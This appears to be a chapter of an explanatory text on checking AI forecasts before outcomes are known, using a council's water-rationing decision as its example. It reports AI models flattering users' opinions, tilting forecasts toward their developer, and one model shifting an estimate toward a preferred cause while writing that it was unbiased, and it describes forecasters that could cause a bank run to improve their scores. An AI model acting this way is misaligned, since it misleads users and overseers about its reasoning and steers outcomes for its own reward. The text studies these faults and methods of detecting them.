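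A model's probability can also move towards the user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of seven model families in which models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it. But some movement may be reasonable, since a person's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates reasonable movement from sycophancy by asking for a probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third person, and with the same opinion as the user's own ("I believe…"). Any extra movement in the third version can't come from the content of the opinion.

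Every model tested showed extra movement, but the amount varied greatly. For a very small Llama model, the average effect of adding the user's opinion would move a probability from 50% to about 76%, and almost none of this shift occurred when the opinion was someone else's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the most recent model in the study, the average effect would move a probability from 50% to about 54%, and a little under half of that shift was specific to the user's opinion.

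*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) interprets sycophancy about facts as giving the user's opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. On this view, the model's own estimate has moved too far towards the user's, and the model isn't hiding a better one. The council gets a distorted number either way. The user here is probably the vendor's analyst, who may have told the model that the city obviously needs a reservoir.

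The most direct evidence that models' own preferences affect their forecasts comes from Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*. They asked six models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, after the user mentioned possibly investing in a particular AI company. The answer shouldn't depend much on which company it is, but three Claude models gave probabilities 2.3, 3.2 and 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was another one. GPT models showed no such bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2 points higher when the company was Google, which is slightly unfavourable to its maker.

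Some of the models may have taken the question to be about the company's own prospects. To rule this out, the researchers also showed the models a sceptical tweet that merely tagged one company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI using language models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 3.2 points higher when the tweet tagged Anthropic. Its written reasoning mostly didn't mention a possible bias.

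In another test, models estimated quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. For the most biased models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% of the estimates favored the good cause, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. In one case, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and repeatedly lowered its estimate until it reached 36 million. As it did so, it wrote that it was giving its honest answer regardless of the bet, which would have reassured a user who read the reasoning and took it literally.

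Betley and colleagues caution against using these results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse, and a model with no preference between the outcomes tested would show no bias even if its preferences usually affect its answers. Several of the tasks are also artificial. Two of the models showed less than half as much bias on the giraffe-style questions when given the instructions Anthropic publishes for Claude's consumer app. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7.

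These experiments show small tilts in forecasts, but none shows a model garbling its forecasts to protect its calibration. Tilts that always went in the same direction would eventually make a record miscalibrated. But a 6.5-point tilt is enough to raise a forecast from 55% to above the councils' 60% threshold, and detecting it reliably from outcomes would take about 460 independent resolved questions with the same conflict of interest. Betley and colleagues found it without using outcomes, by changing the company's name and asking again.

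## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Several checks can find faults in a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. One is to change a company's name in the question and ask again. The council needs checks like this because its question won't resolve until 2040.

### Whether the answers fit together

Suppose a councillor opens a new session and asks the system how likely the city is to reach 2040 *without* rationing water. It gives 40%, after earlier giving rationing a 70% chance. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the two numbers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. Without knowing any hydrology, she can tell that at least one of them is wrong by five points or more.

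A gambler could profit from this mistake. If the system bet at its own probabilities, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the city rations water, and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The gambler could sell it both tickets for $1.10 and later pay out $1, making 10 cents whatever happens. Economists call this kind of guaranteed profit arbitrage.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure of inconsistency. They treat each stated probability as a price in an imaginary market. A trader who moves a price from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. If the system gives an event the probability *p* and gives its opposite *q*, this comes to

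−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

The trader does best on the councillor's two answers by moving the prices to about 65% and 35%, which add up to 100%. He then earns 0.011 whether or not the city rations water. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about the profit from answers of 50% and 60%.

The error in the total is a poor measure of how much an inconsistency matters. Suppose the system gives the old dam a 1% chance of failing and an 89% chance of surviving. The total is again ten points off, but the risk of failure is 1% by one answer and 11% by the other. That difference matters far more to anyone deciding whether to repair the dam than a difference between 60% and 70% would. These answers score 0.057 on the arbitrage measure, about five times the score of the first pair.

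Other checks use conditional probabilities. Suppose the system gives a 60% chance of a severe drought by 2040, and an 80% chance of rationing if that drought happens. The chance of both must then be 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. If the councillor asks for the chance of both and the system gives 30%, its three answers are inconsistent.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues used ten such checks on language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They took 242 questions from two forecasting platforms and generated another 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They then built sets of logically related questions, and had each model answer every question separately. Here is how strongly some of the checks correlated with the models' Brier scores. A positive number means that the less consistent models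 were also less accurate:

| Check | What should hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Yes" and "no" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Rationing by 2035 is no likelier than rationing by 2040 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(drought) × P(rationing if drought) = P(both) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
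| Two-step conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | The overall probability is the weighted average of the conditional ones | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations, one for each combination of ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency, and the study covered few forecasters. Part of the correlation probably arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so all ten checks together predicted accuracy slightly better than the exam did, and the conditional check predicted it much better.

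One reason may be that the conditional check is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. Its answers to "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, it gives every paraphrase the same number, and it never makes an earlier deadline more likely than a later one. But it fails the conditional check, because its answers imply a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that both events happen, and it says 50%.

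The models of 2024 often failed these checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, exceeded the threshold on more than half of the negation checks. Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing the contradictions would improve forecasts. They replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers with the consistent ones that the trader would choose, such as 65% and 35% for the councillor. This made the model more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but did not reliably improve its consistency on the others or its accuracy. That isn't very surprising, because adjusting 70% to 65% for consistency adds no information about rivers.

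Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by looking at the reasons behind the conflicting answers. Their method has three steps:

1. For each question, a language model writes related ones. These include the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next, such as winning an election by 5% and winning it by 1%.
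2. A forecaster, here GPT-5.1 with web search, answers each of them separately and gives its reasons.
3. A smaller model reads all the answers and reasons together and revises the forecasts.

The smaller model had been trained on earlier questions. On 1,587 new ones from ForecastBench, the contest described earlier, it lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and reduced the various kinds of inconsistency by 82–90%. In the original forecasts, GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed a total of 100% by about 22 points.

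Yuan and colleagues also tried simpler methods on the same forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Revise after reading all the answers and reasons | −9.3% | most |
| Average ten separate forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | about half |
| Move the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | all |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | all |

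The forecasts in the last row were perfectly consistent with one another but less accurate than the contradictory ones the model started with, so buyers cannot rely on consistency alone as a sign of accuracy.

The reasons seem to matter most. When the researchers hid them from the smaller model and showed it only the numbers, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Reasons can show a reader which answer to trust, for example when one relies on last month's reservoir levels and the other overlooks them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, because the smaller model had learned from the outcomes of past questions as well as from contradictions. Averaging ten forecasts, with no such training, achieved about two thirds of the gain. It also isn't clear that the method would help with questions about 2040, since all the questions used to train and test it had resolved within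 months.

The council can do a rough version by hand. It should put each question to the system in a separate session, because a system that can see its earlier answer of 70% will subtract it from 100 to answer the opposite question. When two answers conflict, the councillors should compare the reasons before they average the numbers. They should also choose the questions themselves and not tell the vendor in advance, because a vendor that knows which checks its customers use can adjust the published numbers to pass them. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary look for the questions on which a forecaster is likely to contradict itself.

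### Consistent and wrong about every town

A forecaster can pass every possible consistency check and still be completely wrong. In the earlier example, towns A and B had water shortages last summer and C, D and E did not. A forecaster who was certain of the opposite for every town would have a Brier score of 1, the worst possible score. But she could answer any number of related questions without contradicting herself. She would give a shortage in A a 0% chance and no shortage in A a 100% chance, and she would say that C and D were certain to run short together. Her answers are consistent because they all describe one possible summer, even though it differs from the real one.

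Computer models can easily produce forecasts that are consistent with one another but wrong. Suppose a system simulates a thousand possible futures for a city's river, finds water rationing in 700 of them, and forecasts a 70% chance of rationing. It can answer every related question by counting in the same thousand futures, so its answers will always be consistent. If the model assumes too much evaporation, all thousand futures will be too dry and the 70% will be too high, but comparing the answers with one another won't reveal the error.

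If a forecaster's numbers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that they are right. The checks are still useful for questions like the council's, where most other evidence is missing. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028 so that anyone could find faults in a forecaster years before the outcomes were known.

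### Scoring forecasters against one another

If nobody can compare a forecast with the outcome, one can still compare it with what other people say. Drazen Prelec proposed a method for this in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. Answers that are more common than people predicted score higher.

Suppose a hundred hydrologists say whether they expect the city to ration water by 2040. On average they predict that 25% of the group will say yes, but 40% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. Those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, because "no" was less common than predicted. (Everyone also gets a separate score for how well they predicted the group's answers, and the average prediction is a geometric mean.)

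This rewards honesty because people's own opinions affect what they think others believe. A hydrologist who expects rationing has usually seen a reason to, and she will assume that some of her colleagues have seen it too. She therefore expects more yes answers than colleagues who disagree with her do, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that answering honestly is each person's best choice if the others are honest too, the group is large, and its members start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule.

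Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, is simpler. Forecasters predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters and are scored by how close they get, so they can be scored and paid for a forecast about 2040 as soon as both groups have answered. If a forecaster can't talk to the other group and thinks its members are skilled, her best guess about their answer is her own best estimate of the truth.

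Both methods reward people for reporting what they believe, whether or not they are right. Suppose the true probability of rationing is 40%, and two groups of AI systems both say 70% because they all use the same language model and its estimate of how much water farms will need is wrong. Under reciprocal scoring with squared errors, each group gets a perfect score of 0. A hydrologist who correctly says 40% gets a penalty of 0.09, so to win the prize she should say 70% too. The truth serum has the same weakness. If every hydrologist learned from the same textbook and it underestimates droughts, their honest answers will repeat its error, and the scores will only show who answered honestly.

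The independence of the sources therefore matters as much here as it did for counting agreement. AI systems also have an easier way to win than human forecasters do, because a system that knows which model its rivals use can run that model and copy its answer. A human forecaster has to think about the river because she can't see what the other group is thinking.

### Checking a sample of the sources

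A reader can check some of what a forecast relies on, such as its sources, before the outcome is known. Suppose the council's report cites 212 sources, as the forecast about respiratory infections did, and misreports 21 of them. Some of the 21 may not exist, and others may not say what the report claims.

A councillor who has an afternoon can pick 20 sources at random and look them up. The chance that the first one is fine is 191/212. If it is, the chance that the second is fine is 190/211, and so on down to 172/193. The product of these 20 fractions is about 0.11, so she has an 11% chance of finding nothing wrong and an 89% chance of catching at least one error. The odds are much worse if the report misreports only two sources:

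| Sources checked | Time at five minutes each | Chance of missing all 21 errors | Chance of missing both of 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 minutes | 34% | 91% |
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 11% | 82% |
| 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1% | 66% |
| 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | almost zero | 28% |

Checking a small random sample of citations is good for detecting a report that is careless throughout, but it will probably miss a single false citation, which can be enough to make the forecast unreliable. If the 70% depends mainly on one study of river flows, misreporting that study could distort the forecast more than misreporting 20 newspaper articles about lawns.

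The councillor should therefore begin with the sources that matter most. She can ask the system to name them, but a better test is to remove a source, run the forecast again and see how far the number moves. After checking the handful that move it most, she can check a random sample of 20 from the rest. She should draw the sample herself after the vendor delivers the final report, because a vendor that knew which sources she would check could make sure those were right.

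If she checks 20 sources and finds no errors, the report could still easily misreport a tenth of its 212 sources. Even if it misreported 28 of them, or 13%, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. If she finds two errors, she learns that the report is unreliable about its sources, but not whether the forecast is too high or too low.

An accurate citation can also point to an inaccurate source. A report that correctly quotes a 1998 estimate of the city's water use will pass a citation check even if the estimate was poor or the city has since doubled in size.

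### Making the vendor prove a claim about its data

Citations are easy to look up, but a forecast may rest on more data than anyone on the council could read. Suppose the water company has ten million meter readings, and the vendor says they cover every kind of household in every season. The council can send someone to read a few hundred meters. That seems too few to confirm a claim about ten million readings, and the vendor, which has all of them, has a reason to exaggerate.

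Computer scientists have studied this problem in the abstract. Biswas, Bun and colleagues, in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, describe it as a meeting between a "data-poor verifier" and a prover who has plenty of data but whom the verifier doesn't trust. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, set out the model. The prover knows everything about how often each possible value occurs in the data. The verifier can only draw values at random, one at a time, and ask the prover questions. The prover claims that the data have some property, and a good method of questioning has to meet two conditions:

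- *Completeness.* If the claim is true, a prover who answers honestly will convince the verifier with a probability of at least 2/3.
- *Soundness.* If the data are far from having the property, the verifier will reject the claim with a probability of at least 2/3, whatever the prover says.

Repeating the questions can bring both probabilities close to 1. Here "far" refers to the distance between two patterns of data, which is the difference between the shares of their data that fall in the set of values where they differ most. If 50% of the readings in one file are from summer and 90% of the readings in another are, the files are at least 0.4 apart.

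The advantage comes from asking questions that only a truthful prover can answer. In one of Chiesa and Gur's examples, the possible values are numbered in a row and the claim is that no two neighbouring numbers both occur in the data. The verifier draws a few values, secretly tosses a coin for each, and adds 1 if it lands heads. She then sends the results to the prover and asks for the original values. If the claim is true, he can always tell. If he sees 18 and knows that 17 occurs in the data but 18 doesn't, the verifier must have added 1. But if both occur, he can't tell whether an 18 was originally a 17, so he has to guess and will sometimes be wrong. A few samples are enough, however many possible values there are. Without a prover, the number of samples needed grows at least roughly as the square root of the number of possible values.

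The coin tosses must stay secret, or the prover could undo the changes without knowing anything about the data. Chiesa and Gur proved that secrecy matters in general. If the verifier reveals her coin tosses as she makes them, a prover can still help, but much less. The number of samples she takes multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least about as large as the number of samples she would need on her own.

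### From nearly *N* samples to about √*N*

Unlike the artificial claim about neighbouring numbers, the vendor's claim about coverage is realistic. Suppose each meter reading falls into one of *N* categories, where a category combines a street, a month and a level of use. The vendor's claim is about how many of these categories occur in the data, which statisticians call the support size. Entropy, a related quantity, measures how evenly the readings are spread across the categories. It is zero if every reading is in the same category and highest if all the categories are equally common.

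Someone who can only draw samples needs about *N*/log *N* of them to estimate either quantity, which is not much fewer than *N*. Rare categories make the estimate difficult, because a category she hasn't seen after many draws may be missing from the data or just uncommon.

*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) showed that a prover reduces this to about √*N*. The verifier sends one message and the prover sends one back. She can then confirm that his figure for the entropy, the support size, or the distance between the data and a perfectly even spread is approximately right. With a million categories, √*N* is 1,000. The real number would be larger, because these formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but the gap between √*N* and *N* grows quickly as the number of categories increases. The theory first assumed a prover with unlimited computing power. According to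 *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026), Herman and Rothblum's later *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* gave protocols for the same kind of claim in which both sides need only a feasible amount of computing.

For some claims, √*N* is also the least that will do. Suppose the vendor claims that all the categories are equally common. To see what the difficulty is, compare data that are spread evenly over a million categories with data that are spread evenly over half a million of them. A few dozen samples will look the same in both cases, since they will nearly all be different from one another. The verifier learns something only when a category comes up twice, and with a million categories this usually takes more than a thousand draws. (The same arithmetic explains why a group of 23 people probably includes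 two with the same birthday.)

Chiesa and Gur pointed out why a prover can't help with this claim. There is only one perfectly even spread, so the verifier already knows everything an honest prover would say about it and could play both parts herself. If talking to a prover let her confirm the claim with 50 samples, she could also confirm it with 50 samples and no prover, which is impossible.

### How to verify a pattern with a handful of samples

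Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, got around this limit by reversing the claim. They point out that sellers don't want to prove that their data are perfectly even, because a buyer could produce such data with a random number generator. Sellers want to show that their data contain a pattern worth paying for. So the researchers asked how many samples it takes to verify that data are *not* evenly spread, and found that a constant number is enough, regardless of the number of categories.

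In the council's case, the protocol would go like this:

1. The council secretly tosses a coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, the council draws a real meter reading at random and notes its category. If it lands tails, the council ignores the data and picks one of the *N* categories at random, giving each the same chance.
3. It sends the category to the vendor without saying where it came from.
4. The vendor guesses whether the category came from a real reading. Its best strategy is to say "real" if the category is at least as common in the data as it would be under an even spread, and "random" otherwise.
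5. The council accepts the answer if the guess is right.

Suppose half of the categories account for 90% of the readings. The vendor says "real" when a reading falls in this common half and "random" when it does not. It is then right about 90% of the real readings and 50% of the random ones. If the council is equally likely to send either kind, the vendor is right in 70% of rounds on average.

Now suppose the vendor is lying and the readings are spread evenly. A real reading and a random pick are then equally likely to fall in any given category, so the category contains no information about the coin. The vendor will guess right half of the time, however much computing power it has. In general, the best possible success rate is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the distance between the data and an even spread, which is 0.4 if the vendor is telling the truth.

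One round tells the council very little, because a lying vendor passes half the time. But the council can play 100 rounds and believe the vendor if the vendor guesses right in at least 60. An honest vendor with this data will fail about 1% of the time, and a lying one will pass about 3% of the time. The 100 rounds require about 50 real readings, whether there are a thousand categories or a billion. The council should play the rounds one after another, because Canonne and colleagues proved that repetition works that way but left open whether sending all the questions at once is as safe.

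A vendor might be reluctant to help if its answers gave away its data. Herman and Rothblum's method reveals a lot, because the verifier learns how many categories have each frequency. Canonne and colleagues designed a version of their protocol that reveals almost nothing to a council that follows the rules, except that the claim is true. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. It works here because the council already knows the right answer to each question it asks, so it learns very little when the vendor gives that answer.

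The same trick can verify that two things are related. Suppose the vendor says that hot days and high water use go together in the records. The council picks two days at random. Depending on a coin toss, it sends the vendor either the temperature and water use of the first day, or the temperature of the first day with the water use of the second. The vendor has to guess whether the pair is genuine. If temperature and water use were unrelated, a mixed pair would look just like a real one and the vendor could only guess. If they are closely related, it will notice that a freezing day with record water use is probably a mixture. (The council should round the figures first. Given exact ones, the vendor could simply look up whether that pair appears in its file.)

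Canonne and colleagues also consider two data owners who want to show that their data differ, although neither has seen the other's. A council paying for a second forecast might want to know whether its two vendors' data differ. But vendors with very different data could still make the same mistake about evaporation, so a proof that their data differ wouldn't show that their forecasts were independent.

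### What the proofs leave out

All these protocols require the council to have some genuine samples. It can read meters itself, but it can't measure the river as it was in 1985. If the vendor supplies the samples, it can invent them. Canonne and colleagues suggest that the owner could commit to its data before it knows which records the buyer will ask for. This would stop a vendor from changing a record after the buyer asks for it, but not from committing to false records.

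The guarantees also apply only to claims that are far from true. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) studies a verifier who can look up individual entries in a file of *n* entries. With a prover's help, she can check a very wide class of claims about the file by reading about √*n* of them. For 40 years of daily river measurements, that is about 120 entries out of 14,600, ignoring the factors that such formulas leave out. But she is only sure to catch a false claim if a substantial share of the file would have to change to make it true. If a vendor has altered three days in a 40-year record, she will probably miss it, just as she would probably miss a few bad citations if she checked a random sample.

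Protecting privacy can take away some of the benefit. A meter reading shows when a family was away, and Du and colleagues ask why a council that doesn't trust the vendor to tell the truth should trust it with such records. The standard protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what an outsider sees. They proved that when this protection is very strict, secret coin tosses no longer give the verifier an advantage in protocols with one question and one answer. Strict privacy makes her question depend very little on her particular sample, so the prover can work out what she is likely to ask and the question becomes a weak test. When the protection is very loose, the advantage returns.

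The most important limit of the protocols, whatever their details, is that they let the council check only claims about existing data. Consistency checks and spot checks are limited in the same way, since they test whether the system's answers agree and whether it quoted its sources correctly. The reservoir decision depends on rainfall, farming and politics in the 2030s, for which no data exist yet.

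If the system simulates possible futures, the council could check a random sample of them. A thousand simulations would be enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, how often the vendor's model produces rationing. This would catch a vendor that had computed 55% and published 70%, but it wouldn't show whether the simulated futures resemble the real one.

### What a debate between AI systems adds

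All these checks require the council to decide where to look. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving that job to a second AI system. In their proposal, which is related to interactive proofs, two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less knowledgeable human judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The judge can't follow the whole argument but may be able to check the one step that the two sides end up disagreeing about.

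An opposing AI system would help most with errors that random checks miss. If the council's report misrepresents two important sources out of 212, a councillor who opens 20 at random has an 82% chance of missing both. An opposing system could read all 212 in minutes and tell her which two to open. She wouldn't need to trust it, because she could check those two sources herself.

Checking a claim is harder when no single source can settle it. A dishonest debater can break the claim into many plausible steps so that one must be wrong but the honest debater can't work out which. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate for this problem, in which one system divides the claim into smaller ones and the other gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. They proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computing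 power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A forecast that adds up many small and uncertain effects might not meet that condition.

The experiments from 2026 described earlier give only modest support. Palod and colleagues showed people arguments for and against an answer, which may have helped them reject wrong answers, but unlike in a debate, the arguments contained no replies to each other. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a judge who can't check claims may side with whichever system makes more of them.

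The council would therefore get the most from a debate by limiting each side to a few objections that somebody can check in the time available. A councillor can settle a dispute about what a study of river flows found by reading the study. If the two systems disagree about how the city's politicians will respond to a drought in 2038, she has no such source to consult and is left judging which system sounds more convincing.

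## Forecasts that change what they predict

If a newspaper reports a 70% chance of water rationing, some households will stop watering their lawns, and rationing will become less likely. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event. It is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome closer to what was forecast, and self-defeating if it moves the outcome further away.

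A forecast can help cause or prevent the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers choose that road and fill it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two more examples. A forecast of inflation can push inflation towards the predicted level, and a forecast that a candidate is almost certain to win can keep her voters at home and make the election close.

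*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask for a warning usually hope it will help prevent what it predicts. If the city saves enough water because of the 70% forecast, the warning has worked, even though it may later look wrong.

### Whether a published forecast can still be accurate

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to economic forecasts would always invalidate them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him by showing that a public forecast can allow for its own effect and still be accurate. Herbert Simon did the same that year in a separate paper on elections.

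Let *R*(*q*) be the probability of the event after someone publishes the forecast *q*. The forecast is accurate if *R*(*q*) = *q*, which makes *q* a fixed point of *R*. At least one accurate forecast exists if *R* has no jumps. A graph of *R*(*q*) against *q*, with both axes running from 0% to 100%, shows why. Accurate forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts at or above the diagonal and ends at or below it, so without jumps it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

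Suppose the city has a 70% chance of rationing if people expect none, and every ten points added to the published forecast lower that chance by four points. Publishing 70% would then lower the chance to 42%, and publishing 42% instead would make it 53%. The only accurate public forecast is 50%, although a forecaster who published nothing would be right to believe 70%. If the situation repeated, she could approach 50% by publishing, each time, the chance that her last forecast produced: 70%, 42%, 53%, 49% and so on. The forecasts converge because changing the forecast by ten points changes the outcome by less than ten.

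The proof requires that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden change in the outcome. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors think the result rarely applies because this requirement is so unrealistic. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold. A council vote can work the same way. Suppose the council will build the reservoir if the forecast is at least 60%, and the reservoir would cut the risk of rationing from 70% to 5%. A forecast of 60% or more then leads to a 5% risk, and a lower one to a 70% risk, so no forecast is accurate.

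Perdomo proves that a forecaster can stay calibrated despite jumps like this by choosing some forecasts at random. Suppose many towns are in the council's position. The system picks 15% of them at random and tells them 60%, and it tells the rest 59.9%. The first group builds, and 5% of those towns ration water. The rest don't build, and 70% of them ration. Overall, about 60% of the towns ration, so a calibration chart that rounds to whole percentages will show that forecasts of 60% came true 60% of the time. Perdomo's guarantee covers any test that, like this chart, treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. But towns that relied on the system would have decided whether to build based on a random difference of 0.1 percentage points.

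The council can mostly avoid the problem by asking for the risk *if it doesn't build*. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that making a forecast conditional on the response to it prevents the forecast from affecting the outcome through that response. Households would still react to the forecast, but the council's vote could no longer make it wrong.

### A forecaster that gains from a bank run

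Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if published. Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. The chance is 10% if the published forecast is below 50%, and 97% otherwise. A published forecast of either 10% or 97% would therefore be accurate.

The two accurate forecasts get different scores. An accurate forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.029 for the 97% forecast. Lower is better, so a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy does better by publishing 97% and causing the run. The expected score is worst at 50%, so rewarding accuracy also rewards making events more predictable.

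A system could come to behave this way without anyone intending it. Hudson lists several ways this could happen, including the system searching for the forecast with the best expected score, and selection through economic competition. As an example of competition, suppose forty newspapers each use a different system to forecast runs on different local banks. Every forecast is accurate, but half the systems happen to publish a 10% chance of a run and the other half 97%. After enough forecasts, the systems that publish 97% will have better Brier scores, and newspapers that compare records will switch to them.

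Training only on past events doesn't directly reward this behaviour, because a forecast made today can't affect a bank run that has already happened. But Hudson warns that a system trained this way might still start to steer outcomes once people use it and it can detect that its forecasts have effects.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They call a model performatively *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that appear after its release. They call it performatively *optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own release would produce. In the bank example, 10% and 97% are both stable, but only 97% is optimal.

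Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the same framework to separate learning from steering:

loss after release = loss on current data + change in loss because the data change

Learning reduces the first term and steering reduces the second. Suppose the newspaper has been publishing 10%. On the outcomes this produces, a forecast of 97% would score 0.1 × 0.03² + 0.9 × 0.97² = 0.847, which is very poor. Its score after publication is 0.029, so its whole advantage comes from steering. Nobody who tested the two forecasts on the old data would choose 97%, but once the newspaper had switched to it, the new data would make it look right. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

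Steering can also do good. In one of Perdomo's examples, the probability of an event always ends up within one percentage point of the forecast. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a number just above it is practically calibrated, but scores about 0.25 (lower is better) because the outcome is close to a coin toss. One who says 0% scores 0.01. If the event is a student failing a course, the 0% forecast also has the better effect, because almost every student passes. But a forecaster who said 100% would score just as well while causing nearly every student to fail.

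### Scoring rules designed for forecasts with effects

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a different scoring rule could make honest reporting the best strategy again. They first showed that the usual rules have another fault: the forecast with the best expected score is often inaccurate.

In their bank-run example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the published forecast, and a forecast is accurate only if it is 10%, 60% or 90%. By their formula, publishing 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and gives an expected Brier score of 0.054. Lower scores are better, and an accurate forecast can get 0.09 at best. The forecaster therefore scores best by announcing that a run is certain, even though its chance is only 94.6%.

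The fault remains when only one forecast would be accurate. Suppose that forecast is 70%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of a run by three points. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.210. A forecast of 85% raises the chance of a run to only 74.5%, but has a better (lower) expected score of 0.201. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions and leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

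They found a remedy for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast's effect on the event has a known limit, a designer can choose a proper scoring rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as she likes. The drawback is that the penalty for an error has to vary enormously with the probability. In their example, a human expert stands to gain or lose millions of dollars near a probability of 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule that achieves high accuracy this way has the same drawback, and that no proper scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy when there are three or more possible outcomes.

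Such a rule also leads the forecaster to prefer either the highest or the lowest of several accurate forecasts. In the bank example, a designer could choose a version that favours the lowest, but only because she already knows that a run is the outcome to avoid. For an election or a merger, choosing either version would mean taking a side.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its effects on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that treat the outcome as fixed while they adjust the forecast, then observe the new outcome and adjust again. Under suitable conditions this leads to an accurate forecast, as the repeated revisions from 70% towards 50% did. If several forecasts would be accurate, the one the system reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a system that starts at 40% will end at 10%, and one that starts at 60% will end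 at 97%. The run may still happen, but not because it would earn the system a better score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a similar predictor, whose training receives no direct signal from the consequences of its forecasts.

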